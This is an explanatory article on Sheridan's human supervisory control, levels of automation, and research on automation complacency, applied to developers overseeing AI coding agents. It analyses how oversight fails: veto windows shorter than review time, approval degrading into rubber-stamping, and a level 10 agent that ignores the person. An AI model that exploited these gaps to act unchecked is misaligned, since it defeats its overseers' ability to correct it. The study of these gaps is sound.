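# Sheridan's human supervisory control and its use in AI oversight

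## How supervisory control works

In human supervisory control, a person instructs and adjusts a computer from time to time, while the computer continuously controls a machine or process through its own sensors and motors. Pilots using an autopilot and operators of nuclear power stations work this way. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed the idea with his colleagues from the 1960s onwards. He described five tasks that remain for the person (planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning), and he and William Verplank drew up a ten-step scale from fully manual to fully automatic work. Writers on artificial intelligence have since taken up both the list and the scale, because people who oversee an AI system are similarly supposed to direct it and catch its mistakes while it does the work.

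Sheridan's background combined engineering and psychology. According to MIT News' *Sheridan appointed to Ford Professorship*, he earned engineering degrees at Purdue and UCLA and an MIT doctorate in human-machine systems in 1959, and was later professor of engineering and applied psychology in two MIT departments. In his Human Factors and Ergonomics Society profile, he recalls that MIT let him take psychology courses at Harvard as part of his degree.

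### The problem of delay

Sheridan began with the problem of controlling a distant arm when the signal is delayed. By the early 1960s, people could already handle radioactive material with a pair of linked arms, in which a "slave" arm behind the shielding copied the operator's movements of a "master" arm. If the slave arm were on the Moon, a radio signal would take about two and a half seconds to get there and back, so an operator who steered continuously would be reacting to an old picture and would tend to overshoot. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, Sheridan and Ferrell (1963) measured how delay affects a simple handling task. They found that, under certain circumstances, they could predict how long a delayed job would take from measurements that did not depend on the delay.

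Such a prediction is possible because operators fall into a habit known as "move and wait". They make a small move, stop, wait until the picture shows the result, and only then make the next one. The time for the job is then roughly

time with delay = time without delay + (number of waits × length of delay).

Suppose a job takes ten separate moves and a signal's round trip takes 3 seconds. The operator spends 10 × 3 = 30 seconds waiting. If the machine at the far end holds a stored routine for the whole job, the operator sends one command and loses only 3 seconds.

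This idea led Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) to propose supervisory control. To deal with the delay, they suggested putting a computer-controlled unit at the remote site that could make limited decisions on its own while a person supervised it from a distance. Looking back on this work in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, Sheridan adds that even without a delay, a machine that is about to hit something or drop what it holds can react sooner than a distant operator.

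The sum above is the most waiting time that a stored command could save, and real operators may save much less. McCandlish (1967), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, reported an early test from the same MIT laboratory. Three people, including McCandlish, used a simulated gripper on a computer screen to pick up a block and set it in a narrow hole, with delays of up to 12.8 seconds. Under manual control they moved and waited, and their times rose roughly in a straight line as the delay increased. One needed 90 seconds without delay and 260 seconds with the longest delay. Each second of delay added 11 to 17 seconds to the job, depending on the person, which is about what the formula gives for someone who stops to wait 11 to 17 times.

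McCandlish then gave two of the operators stored routines for grasping the block, finding the hole and letting go. At the longest delay, the routines cut the number of commands by about a third for both operators, who found the work much easier. But they did not get faster. One took 207 seconds with the routines and 210 without, and the other took 286 seconds with them and 230 without. McCandlish's explanation is that they still waited to see that the routine was doing what they had intended before they let it continue. (With no delay, the routines made the job about 50 percent slower, which irritated the operators.) A stored command therefore saves waiting only to the extent that the person is willing to let it run, so the method depended on trust as well as engineering from the start.

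### Two definitions and two computers

By the 1980s engineers were applying the term "supervisory control" to aircraft, power stations and factory robots, so it needed a clear definition. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a US National Research Council workshop, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) give a strict definition and a broad one.

In the strict sense of supervisory control, one or more people set a computer's starting conditions, adjust it intermittently and receive information from it, while the computer itself closes a control loop through sensors, effectors (the parts that act, such as motors and grippers) and the task environment. Closing a loop means acting, sensing the result, and using that result to determine the next action. For example, a gripper closes a loop if it tightens until its force sensor reaches a set value, but not if it just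 tightens for two seconds and stops. In the broad sense, supervisory control only requires that a computer between the person and the process do complex processing, either condensing masses of data into a readable display or expanding a short command into many detailed actions, even if it receives no feedback to correct those actions.

The two definitions differ in how independently the computer acts. Under the strict definition, the computer needs only a blanket authorization from the supervisor to respond to new information. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that the two cases can look identical to the supervisor, who sees and acts through the computer in both and may not know which kind of machine it is. A present-day AI agent, an AI system that pursues a goal through many actions of its own, fits the strict definition. For example, a coding agent edits a file, runs a test, reads the failure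 and edits again without asking.

The full scheme has at least two computers. The *human-interactive* computer takes the person's commands, assesses the situation, shows what is going on and may give advice. The *task-interactive* computer is located with the machine and runs the fast loop of sensing and acting. In the Moon example, the first is on Earth and the second is in the rover. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, presents this split as the fifth of six stages of development, the first of which is a worker doing the job by hand. In the sixth stage, one person supervises several processes, each with its own task-interactive computer.

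That last step is possible because the supervisor's work is intermittent. A person who steers a machine continuously can handle only one, but a person who gives it an instruction every few minutes can turn to others in between, and a single human-interactive computer can pass commands down to many machines. Sheridan and Hennessy call this fanning out, and consider it a proven principle of organization in biology as well as engineering. The drawback, they note, is that the supervisor cannot be aware of everything that happens in the system, and might be unable to digest it all even with full access. They therefore say the human-interactive computer would ideally supply exactly the information a decision needs, present it in the form easiest to understand, draw attention to failures, and lay out possible actions with their likely results.

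Supervisory control doesn't have to be sophisticated. A simple example is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to override the automatic closing.

Sheridan's group also distinguished two ways of dividing work between a person and a computer. They *share* control when both act on the same task at the same time, as when a driver steers while cruise control holds the speed. They *trade* control when one hands the task to the other, as when a pilot switches on the autopilot. A computer that shares control may reduce the person's effort or extend what they can do. A computer that takes over control in a trade may replace the person altogether. A person who intervenes trades control back, which can be awkward because the person and the machine may be in different positions at the handover. With linked arms, for example, the slave arm has moved while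 the operator's master arm stayed where it was.

### The five functions and their loops

Sheridan and Hennessy describe the person's remaining work as a cycle of five steps. The example throughout is an underwater robot that has to take a nut off a bolt.

During *planning*, before anything moves, the supervisor breaks the given goal into subgoals and decides which parts the computer should handle and when it should stop. Here, the supervisor might decide that the nut has to come off before the robot touches the valve behind it, and that the computer can do the unscrewing.

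In *teaching*, or instructing, the operator turns the plan into a program the computer can execute. For the nut, a small program has the arm grip, turn, pull back gently to test whether the nut is free, and then either carry it away or repeat the steps. The operator can type the program or demonstrate parts of it by moving the arm.

In *monitoring*, the supervisor watches the automatic operation to see whether it is satisfactory. Monitoring includes small corrections, as long as automatic control continues while the person makes them. For example, an operator is still monitoring when they slightly reduce the grip force while the routine runs.

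*Intervening* means interrupting the automatic loop to switch tasks, handle an emergency by hand or make a repair. Sometimes the automation acts first. In the nuclear plants of 1984, as Sheridan and Hennessy describe them, electronics triggered the insertion of the boron rods when something went extremely wrong, and the operators took the follow-up actions. The operators had to manage less threatening failures entirely by themselves.

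*Learning* means that the supervisor uses the experience to improve the next plan, for example by noting that this type of nut sticks or that the routine fails in murky water.

Three feedback loops of different lengths connect the steps. The short loop runs within monitoring, where the supervisor watches, adjusts and watches again with little or no delay. The intermediate loop runs from intervening back to teaching, in which the supervisor stops the machine, gives it new instructions and restarts it. The long loop runs from learning back to planning and may take days or months. The longer the loop, the more the machine does before a correction reaches it.

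Sheridan's list of the supervisor's functions varied. He wrote "teach" in some places and "instruct" or "program" in others. In *Automation*, he counts six functions, with *diagnosing* problems as a separate step between monitoring and intervening. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* likewise has the supervisor detect and diagnose failures before taking over. The longer list is arguably better, because an operator can see that something is wrong without knowing what it is, and would then have to guess how to intervene.

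The human supervisor is there to handle whatever has not been automated. *Superman*, a 1979 report by Brooks and Sheridan, quotes Sheridan as saying, "We automate what we understand and can predict". He said only that one *hopes* the supervisor will take care of the rest. The analogy is with a human boss and subordinates, which explains why the vocabulary includes teaching and trusting, but it doesn't show how well a person can supervise a machine.

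Sheridan (1992), in *Telerobotics, Automation and Human Supervisory Control*, brought together three decades of the MIT laboratory's work. The book treats remote manipulators for space and undersea use, aircraft, process plants and other automated systems as cases of one kind of relation between people and machines, and it ends with the social effects. Sheridan did not claim to have a single model of supervisory control, and the theory chapter is subtitled "Frameworks and Fragments". In *Automation* he compares modeling supervisory control to modeling "management", and thinks it makes no sense to expect one model at that level of generality. The five functions are therefore best read as a description of the supervisor's job. They do not predict how well anyone will do it, and evidence on that has to come from particular systems.

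### SUPERMAN

The laboratory built one such system around 1979 and called it SUPERMAN, for supervisory manipulation. It joined a manipulator with six degrees of freedom to a minicomputer that could store routines and repeat them at a new location. The operator could place the manipulator's hand on any nut, and the computer would run the same unscrewing routine from there.

In *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, Brooks and Sheridan tested whether supervisory control beat manual control even when there was no delay. They chose six tasks: fetching a tool from a rack, putting it back, removing a nut, sorting samples into buckets, opening or closing a valve, and digging with a shovel. They compared supervisory control with four manual modes. The crudest used switches that moved each joint at a fixed rate. The others were a joystick that varied the rate, a master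 arm whose position the slave arm copied, and the same master arm with force feedback, so that the operator felt what the slave arm touched. The full design called for 1,120 runs, but they needed only 680 because the computer's part of some tasks always took the same time.

They divided the time for a supervised task into two parts:

task time = human set-up time + computer performance time.

Set-up is what the person must do before handing over to the computer, such as steering the hand to the nut and lining it up. It depends on where things are and which manual controls the person is using. The computer's part depends mainly on the task's complexity and was the same whichever manual mode came before it. For fetching and returning the tool, the only set-up was pressing a button, and supervisory control helped most on these tasks.

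Overall, supervisory control was faster than three of the four manual modes and slightly slower than the fourth, master-slave control with force feedback. Brooks and Sheridan saw no reason in principle why it should be slower, since a computer could copy the operator's best path and be at least as quick. In practice, their computer lost time calculating coordinates and paths, and it moved the arm along rigid trajectories, while people made fluid, adaptive movements. Error rates were lower under supervisory control than under manual control in every case, although operators sometimes made a new kind of error by pressing the wrong button, which sent the sample to the wrong bucket.

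The evidence is limited because three people did four of the tasks, only one person did the valve and digging tasks, and the most experienced subject, Brooks, had designed the system. However, the conditions favored manual control, because the signal had no delay and the picture was good. The two untrained subjects also gained more from the computer than the trained ones did, which the designer's enthusiasm does not easily explain.

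The equation also leaves out the effort of writing the routine, which may matter more than the small sample. That effort is much more worthwhile when a robot will remove a hundred nuts than when it will remove one. Sheridan noted the same problem with industrial robots, where teaching the machine each new job was a costly bottleneck for small production runs.

### Supervising coding agents

Teaching is the part of the supervisor's job that language models have changed most. A software developer can now describe a task in a few paragraphs of prose, and a coding agent will work out which files and commands to use. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, published in September 2026, Park, Arvi and colleagues asked whether Sheridan's five functions still describe what the supervisor does. They watched 19 experienced developers use agents such as Claude Code and Codex on tasks from their own projects.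 Each developer worked for about 40 minutes while thinking aloud, then drew a diagram of how they supervise.

Park and colleagues adapt Sheridan's five functions into seven stages for developers working with AI agents. Planning remains a stage and includes the first round of teaching, because a plan that is detailed enough already serves as the instructions. One developer said, "The planning itself was the teaching." Teaching is a separate stage only when the developer finds a fault and prompts the agent again to correct it. Developers fixed faults by hand when that was quicker, which Park and colleagues count as another stage.

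Monitoring split into three activities. Sometimes developers watched the agent, reading its reasoning and commands as they appeared. At other times they waited for it while planning another task, supervising another agent or watching YouTube. When the agent had finished, they read its changes and ran tests until they were satisfied, a kind of checking that Sheridan had included in monitoring. Learning also changed, from something Sheridan placed in the supervisor's head to lessons the developers wrote in instruction files and project documents for the agent to read next time.

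Moving from monitoring to review delays correction. A supervisor who is watching can correct the machine within seconds, whereas a reviewer finds the mistake after the agent has built on it and must correct it through the intermediate loop, by giving new instructions and running the agent again. This is often tolerable for code, because a developer can discard a bad change before anyone uses it, but it would be a poor way to supervise a robot arm near a pressure valve.

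To see whether the pattern held more widely, Park and colleagues collected 102 discussion threads posted on three Reddit developer forums between May and August 2026. They hand-coded every relevant passage in a random sample of 30 threads, 1,114 excerpts in all.

| Stage | Excerpts |
|---|---|
| Review | 366 |
| Update assets (written guidance for later tasks) | 230 |
| Plan | 204 |
| Teach | 127 |
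| Wait | 74 |
| Monitor | 73 |
| Manual fix | 40 |

Review outnumbers monitoring five to one in the threads Park and colleagues studied, but this ratio doesn't show how developers divide their time. The researchers ranked several thousand threads by how many passages about supervision a language model found in them and kept the top of the list, so the sample consists of conversations among people with a lot to say on the subject. People also don't write most about what they do most, and watching an agent work gives them little to post about.

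The researchers acknowledge that they may have anchored the diagrams by showing each participant Sheridan's framework before asking for a drawing, even though they told people not to feel bound by it. Anchoring would presumably have pulled the drawings towards Sheridan's five functions, so it casts more doubt on the stages that match his than on waiting and reviewing, which the developers added despite having just seen a scheme without them. The study also did not measure whether any of these habits work, such as whether careful planners had fewer bugs. That gap matters for later proposals to move human oversight into the planning stage.

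Some of the developers on Reddit handed parts of the supervision to other agents. One set agents to notice when another agent was stuck and help it. Another had an "advisor" agent check each piece of work and send it back until it found no more problems. Sheridan and Hennessy allowed for something like this in 1984, noting that the hierarchy might contain further levels of computers supervising computers. The developers still had to decide in advance what the second agent should look for, what should happen when it found a problem, and when the corrections should stop.

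## Levels of automation and whether they predict performance

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) defined ten levels of automation, ranging from a supervisor leaving a computer a little of the work to leaving it nearly all. They were studying remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and they favored partial automation because nobody yet knew how to build a robot that could do such work alone.

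Most later writers use a shorter version of the list, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) published in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The table below paraphrases that version, and the right-hand column applies each level to a coding agent that might merge duplicate customer records in a live database.

| Level | What the computer does | The agent and the duplicate records |
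|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The developer finds and merges the records by hand |
| 2 | Offers all the options | The agent lists every way to clean up the records |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It shortlists two ways |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It recommends merging each pair into the newer record |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It merges the records once the developer agrees |
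| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | It announces the merge, waits a minute and goes ahead |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It merges the records and reports what it did |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | It merges the records and answers if the developer asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | It reports the merge only if it judges that worthwhile |
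| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It merges the records whatever the developer wants |

Level 5 corresponds to what people now call human-in-the-loop control, and level 6 is one form of human-on-the-loop control, in which the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.

The original table took up three pages. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) explain in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that it had one column for the person's functions and another for the computer's, with arrows between them. The short list leaves out the person's column. The original table used the same few functions throughout: requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it, and telling the person about it. At level 1, the person gets the options, selects an action and starts it. Only the person could request options and only the computer could "tell",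 so the scheme assumed a human supervisor who starts the work and then monitors it.

The original title also restricted the scale to "a single elemental decisive step". The agent in the example might read the database without asking but need approval for each merge. Calling the whole agent "level 5" applies a scale meant for one decision to an entire job.

### Four stages, each with its own level

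Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by dividing the work into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. In the database example, the agent might read tables and logs freely, work out which records belong to the same customer, suggest one merge, and wait for approval before carrying it out.

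Parasuraman and colleagues tell designers to choose the degree of automation for each stage by looking first at its likely effect on human performance, then at other criteria, including the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. By these criteria, a company could reasonably let the agent read everything but not let it choose and run a merge that nobody can undo.

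The stages also show how an approval step can miss an earlier error. If the agent mistakes two people with the same name for one customer during analysis, the developer who reads the merge command may find nothing wrong with it. Johnson and colleagues similarly argue that if the computer filters the options and the person has no other way to find out what they were, it is unclear who really holds the power. An agent at level 3 may therefore have more influence than its place on the scale suggests.

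### When the time to veto runs out

In the 1978 description of level 6, the computer informed the person "in plenty of time to stop it", but the 2000 description allowed only a restricted time, which may be too short.

Suppose the agent announces an action every 10 seconds and the developer needs 30 seconds to judge each one. Then

share of actions checked before they run ≤ time between actions ÷ time to judge one = 10 ÷ 30 = 1/3.

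In an hour the agent announces 360 actions and the developer can judge at most 120. The other 240 go ahead unchecked, and for those the system has in practice moved to level 7, where it acts and then informs the developer. A longer veto period only postpones this, because six actions arrive every minute and the developer judges two. The backlog grows by four a minute, and eventually the developer can't reach new actions before their veto period ends. If the veto period is under 30 seconds, the developer can't finish judging even one action. Three agents that each act every 30 seconds create the same problem, which limits how many machines one supervisor can oversee.

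At level 5, the same mismatch would slow the agent down because actions would wait for approval, unless the developer began approving them unread. Level 6 can still work if the developer checks the right actions. If only one action in ten changes any data, and the display marks those actions, the developer has time to judge every marked action but depends on the program that marks them.

Johnson and colleagues also noticed that the description of the original level 6 implies that the person is watching and can stop the computer, but the list of functions beside it does not include "stop".

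### Experiments with students

The scale would be most useful to designers if moving up it had predictable effects on the people involved. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, had 30 people do a simulated control task at various levels of automation. Endsley and Kaber used their own set of levels, which assigned four functions to the person, the computer or both: monitoring displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. The automation failed several times so that they could measure how well people recovered.

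The effects depended on which function the computer took over. People benefited most when it carried out the actions, but only under normal conditions. After a failure, this arrangement made recovery worse. When the computer selected the option, people had a lower workload and better situation awareness (a grasp of what the system is doing and what will happen next), but performance improved only slightly. Performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either generated them alone. This last result is hard to reconcile with any scale that places shared work halfway between manual and automatic work.

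In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a pattern they found in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They named it the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. It is a pattern in which more automation improves routine performance and reduces workload, but worsens performance when the automation fails.

Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and again by outcome. It then used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two orders agreed. Tau is +1 when the orders match, −1 when one reverses the other, and 0 when they are unrelated.

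| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

These figures measure how consistently an outcome rose or fell, not by how much. The averages also hide a lot of variation, and a single ranking can hide the effect of automating one function. When the meta-analysis ranked Endsley and Kaber's conditions from less to more automation, the tau for recovery was only +0.03, even though Endsley and Kaber's own analysis had found that recovery was worse when the computer carried out the actions.

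The harm seemed greatest where automation moved from analyzing information to choosing an action. Six experiments covered this change, but only two of them measured performance after a breakdown, with an average tau of −0.90. Two experiments are weak support for the advice to keep people involved in choosing.

### Experiments with nuclear operators

Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students. The pattern is hard to find in those four. Airline pilots did better at routine work when they had more automation, but military personnel did worse in one experiment and no differently in another, and air traffic controllers showed no effect on any measure. None of the three experiments that measured situation awareness found a loss.

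In the slides *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning reanalyzed four experiments from their years of work with nuclear control room simulators. In one, from 2009, automation brought a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators stepped in only when something failed. The researchers searched the data for moments when a crew had lost track of the plant and found 17 probable cases. After experts examined these cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

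A 1998 experiment raised doubts about whether anyone can assign a level of automation to real work. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six realistic scenarios by level. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification from records of how often and how long the automatic devices had run, and how much the operators had done by hand. They could get almost any classification by changing the formula. This is a problem for rating a whole plant or a whole AI agent, but it matters less for the original scale, which covered one decision at a time.

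The other two experiments, both from 2002, automated the written procedures that operators follow. In the first, automation made routine work more efficient but had no effect on workload, situation awareness or performance after a failure. The participants worked alone and did not have to use the system. The slides describe them as mostly engineers in one place but as licensed operators in another.

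The second was a better test, and Jamieson and Skraaning later published it as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a simulator of a complete control room, at four degrees of automation starting from manual. Situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Neither workload nor performance after a failure changed as predicted.

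Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, for five reasons. The most serious is that the fault was in a plant valve, not in the automated procedure system, and a reliable system that helps people deal with plant faults might well help more as it does more. They also objected that the measure of situation awareness tested whether operators knew which readings were important, but not whether they knew the current readings. The experiment had no measure of routine performance, and with eight crews in each condition it might have missed a real effect. Finally, in their own ratings, operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties as automation increased, which fits the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because the performance measures showed no corresponding decline.

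Jamieson and Skraaning remained skeptical in their rejoinder, *The Harder They Fall* (2020). Their argument about the student experiments is strong, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings. But the objection about the valve is also strong, because it means Jamieson and Skraaning's best experiment did not show what skilled crews do when their own automation misleads them. A skilled developer supervising a coding agent is in that untested position, because the agent may itself choose the wrong action.

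Wickens defends the levels but does not regard the trade-off as inevitable. In a contribution to Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, Wickens describes earlier work in which more automation improved routine performance without necessarily harming the response to failures. Wickens suggests that clear displays may help people respond to failures, and so may training them to expect surprises and understand how the automation works. If so, two systems at the same level could affect their supervisors quite differently.

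### Objections to a single scale

Johnson and colleagues think the levels focus on the wrong thing, the computer's independence, when good joint work depends on what the person and the computer need from each other. They distinguish two senses of autonomy. A machine is *self-sufficient* if it can do a task without help and *self-directed* if it is free from outside control. An agent that can perform the whole merge but does nothing until the developer orders it to is fully self-sufficient but not at all self-directed, and placing it halfway up the scale would convey neither fact.

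Johnson and colleagues would rather have designers go through each function and list what the person and the computer need from each other. To approve an action, for example, the person needs the computer's reasons and its level of confidence, and the computer needs any limits on what it may do. For the database, the developer would want to see how many records will change and whether a backup exists, and the agent would need an instruction to leave disputed accounts alone. One agent might exchange all this information while another offers only a yes-or-no button, yet both would be at level 5. Johnson and colleagues also value help that the task does not strictly require, such as warnings and progress reports. They think this help distinguishes great teams from good ones, but they base that on observation and report no experiment.

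In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that a single scale makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control, and he treats the two as separate dimensions. An airbag has high automation and little human control, because nobody has time to intervene. Playing the piano is the reverse, because the player wants to master it. A surgical robot can be high on both, because its automation lets the surgeon make more precise cuts in hard-to-reach places. A coding agent could also be high on both if it prepared the whole merge on a copy of the database, showed the developer every difference and provided a way to undo the change. The developer would do less work than at level 5 and have more control over the result.

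This is a good argument about the design of whole systems, but the choice that Sheridan and Verplank described remains. When the agent is ready to change the live database, it either waits for the developer or goes ahead. Much of the conflict comes from applying a scale for one step to everything a machine does. The critics also disagree about the remedy. Johnson and colleagues want machines to behave more like teammates, which Shneiderman rejects.

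Sheridan largely accepted the complaint that people overused the levels. He remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published descriptions more seriously than expected, as both Johnson and colleagues and Shneiderman note. Shneiderman also believes that full automation is the scale's underlying goal, but the 1978 report gives some reason to doubt this. In it, Sheridan and Verplank predicted that better computers would replace some human functions, place greater demands on others, and increase the need for good interaction between people and computers.

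Other defenders want to repair the scale. David Kaber, who helped run the 1999 experiment, came to doubt how well the levels predict performance. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he would still keep them in a more detailed form because they are useful and designers have nothing better. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the trade-off model can address some of Kaber's concerns. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a model that predicts poorly is not useful, and that the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep it.

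They also cite attempts to use the levels in practice. Several airlines wrote policies around a fixed hierarchy of automation levels, then dropped the hierarchy because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that don't fit a single order. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. These cases suggest that the levels are a poor guide to detailed design, though they may still help people describe who makes a particular decision.

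In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) return to the human role, ranking an agent's autonomy by what the user does, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help, while an observer mainly watches. They treat the level as a design decision separate from the agent's capability, so the same model could merge records with the developer as operator in one product and as observer in another. But the scale still has only one dimension, and classifying a user as an approver does not ensure that they have the 30 seconds they need to judge each action.

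## Why supervisors miss automation failures

A supervisor who has time to judge an action may still misjudge it or not look at it at all. The classic explanation is in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. She pointed out that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator the tasks they don't know how to automate. In practice, these tasks are watching the automation and taking over when it fails. When the operator has to take over, something is probably wrong with the plant, so the operator needs more skill than usual. But the automation has removed the routine work that kept the operator skilled and informed.

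### Losing skill and losing track

Unlike awareness, skill decays slowly through lack of use. When experienced operators move a plant to a new output level, they make few adjustments and the output changes smoothly, while a novice's output swings around the target. After a long period of only watching, a former expert may control the plant like a novice. A swinging reading could then mean either a fault in the plant or a clumsy correction. Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

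Operators can lose situation awareness much faster than they lose their skills. Those who ran a plant manually might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Besides learning the current readings, they worked out predictions and decisions they would need later. Someone who has not been controlling the plant lacks this understanding, and has to act on very little information if an alarm requires an immediate response.

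Loss of skill and loss of current knowledge about the plant need different remedies. Operators can maintain their skill by practicing by hand or on a simulator, but they need time to find out what the plant has been doing for the past hour. Bainbridge therefore recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap, and a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds. This approach is harder to apply to an aircraft, which cannot simply be shut down in flight.

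Bainbridge, citing Norman Mackworth's vigilance studies, wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can alert them to a failure, but then someone must notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The automation may also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, a controller can keep the readings normal during a slow leak until the leak exceeds what it can correct.

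Bainbridge thought that if a computer makes decisions because it is faster than a person and can weigh more factors, its human monitor cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The monitor can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and may have no good basis for that judgment.

### Complacency in a flight simulator

Bainbridge reasoned from industrial practice and earlier research. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how well people catch automation failures while busy with other work. In two experiments, 40 people flew a simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

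The researchers varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed either high or low for some participants and switched between the two levels every 10 minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures than those with changing reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability changed.

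The single-task result suggests that boredom wasn't the only reason people missed failures. If it had been, removing their other tasks should have made monitoring duller and detection worse. Tracking and fuel management seem instead to have drawn attention away from an automated routine that always behaved the same way. The result doesn't refute Bainbridge's point about vigilance, because a simulator with enough malfunctions to measure detection is much more eventful than a control room where nothing goes wrong for months.

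Complacency means checking automation less than its risk warrants. Automation bias means following an automated suggestion instead of searching for evidence oneself. Suppose an agent proposes to merge two customer records. A complacent developer never opens the records, while a biased developer opens them, sees two different dates of birth, and accepts the merge because the agent recommended it. Automation bias can also mean doing nothing because the aid has raised no alarm. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) describes a 1999 flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues in which people with an automated aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to flag, while people without an aid missed 3 percent.

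Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on automation complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. They found complacency mainly when several tasks compete for a person's attention. Complacency and bias both affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not remove complacency, and training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. Telling a reviewer to be careful or adding a second reviewer is therefore unlikely to be enough.

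### Trust and the cost of looking

How much people check a machine depends partly on how far they trust it. Sheridan and Hennessy stressed in 1984 that operators act on how trustworthy they perceive a system to be, regardless of how trustworthy it actually is. An operator who distrusts a sound system wastes time checking its details, and beyond some point would rather do the job by hand. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch it to manual. Operators can also trust a system too much. Sheridan and Hennessy cite a 1982 study in which fairly inexperienced operators chose a computer's help even though readily available evidence showed that they could do the task better and faster themselves.

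Trust also covers a system's reports about itself, such as its warning lights. Sheridan and Hennessy expected people's trust to become more accurate with time if the system gives reasonable feedback. That condition is hard to meet, because a supervisor who misses a failure takes it for a success and so has another reason to check less.

Neville Moray, a psychologist who took part in the workshop behind the 1984 report, objected to treating every missed failure as a sign of complacency. He and Inagaki argued in 2000 that a supervisor with several things to watch can look at each only some of the time, so even an ideal monitor will miss a failure that happens between looks. To show complacency, a researcher has to show that the supervisor looked less often than an ideal monitor would have.

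A simple rule illustrates the point. Looking is worthwhile when

chance of failure × loss if nobody catches it > cost of looking.

Suppose the chance of failure is 1 in 1,000 and a check takes 1 minute. If a missed failure would take 100 minutes to repair, a check saves 100 ÷ 1,000 = 0.1 minutes on average, so the supervisor should skip it. If the repair would take 10,000 minutes, a check saves 10 minutes on average and is worth doing. A supervisor who skips the check in the first case will miss every such failure without being careless.

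Moray's argument suggests another explanation for the flight simulation results. When people also had to track a target and manage fuel, each look at the automated routine took time from those tasks. Looking had almost no downside when monitoring was their only task, and they detected failures very well. An ideal monitor would show the same difference. The argument is less able to explain the results for people whose routine was constantly unreliable, since frequent failures are a reason to look more often. Detection scores alone can't settle the matter because they don't measure how often anyone looked.

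### How developers check coding agents

Software developers face the same choice about where to spend their attention. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025. They found four kinds of oversight:

- *A priori control* sets limits before the work starts, for example with a list of things the agent may never delete.
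- *Co-planning* means drafting the plan with the agent and dividing the job into small pieces that the developer can test separately.
- *Real-time monitoring* means following the agent's actions and stopping it if necessary.
- *Post hoc review* means inspecting and correcting the finished work.

The developers talked most about review and rarely monitored in real time, as the later study of 19 developers also found. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that monitoring seemed unnecessary because the tasks were small and the agents finished them quickly. When developers did notice trouble during a run, they often noticed it from an indirect sign, such as an unusually long running time. One developer found that correcting the agent midway didn't get it back on track, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

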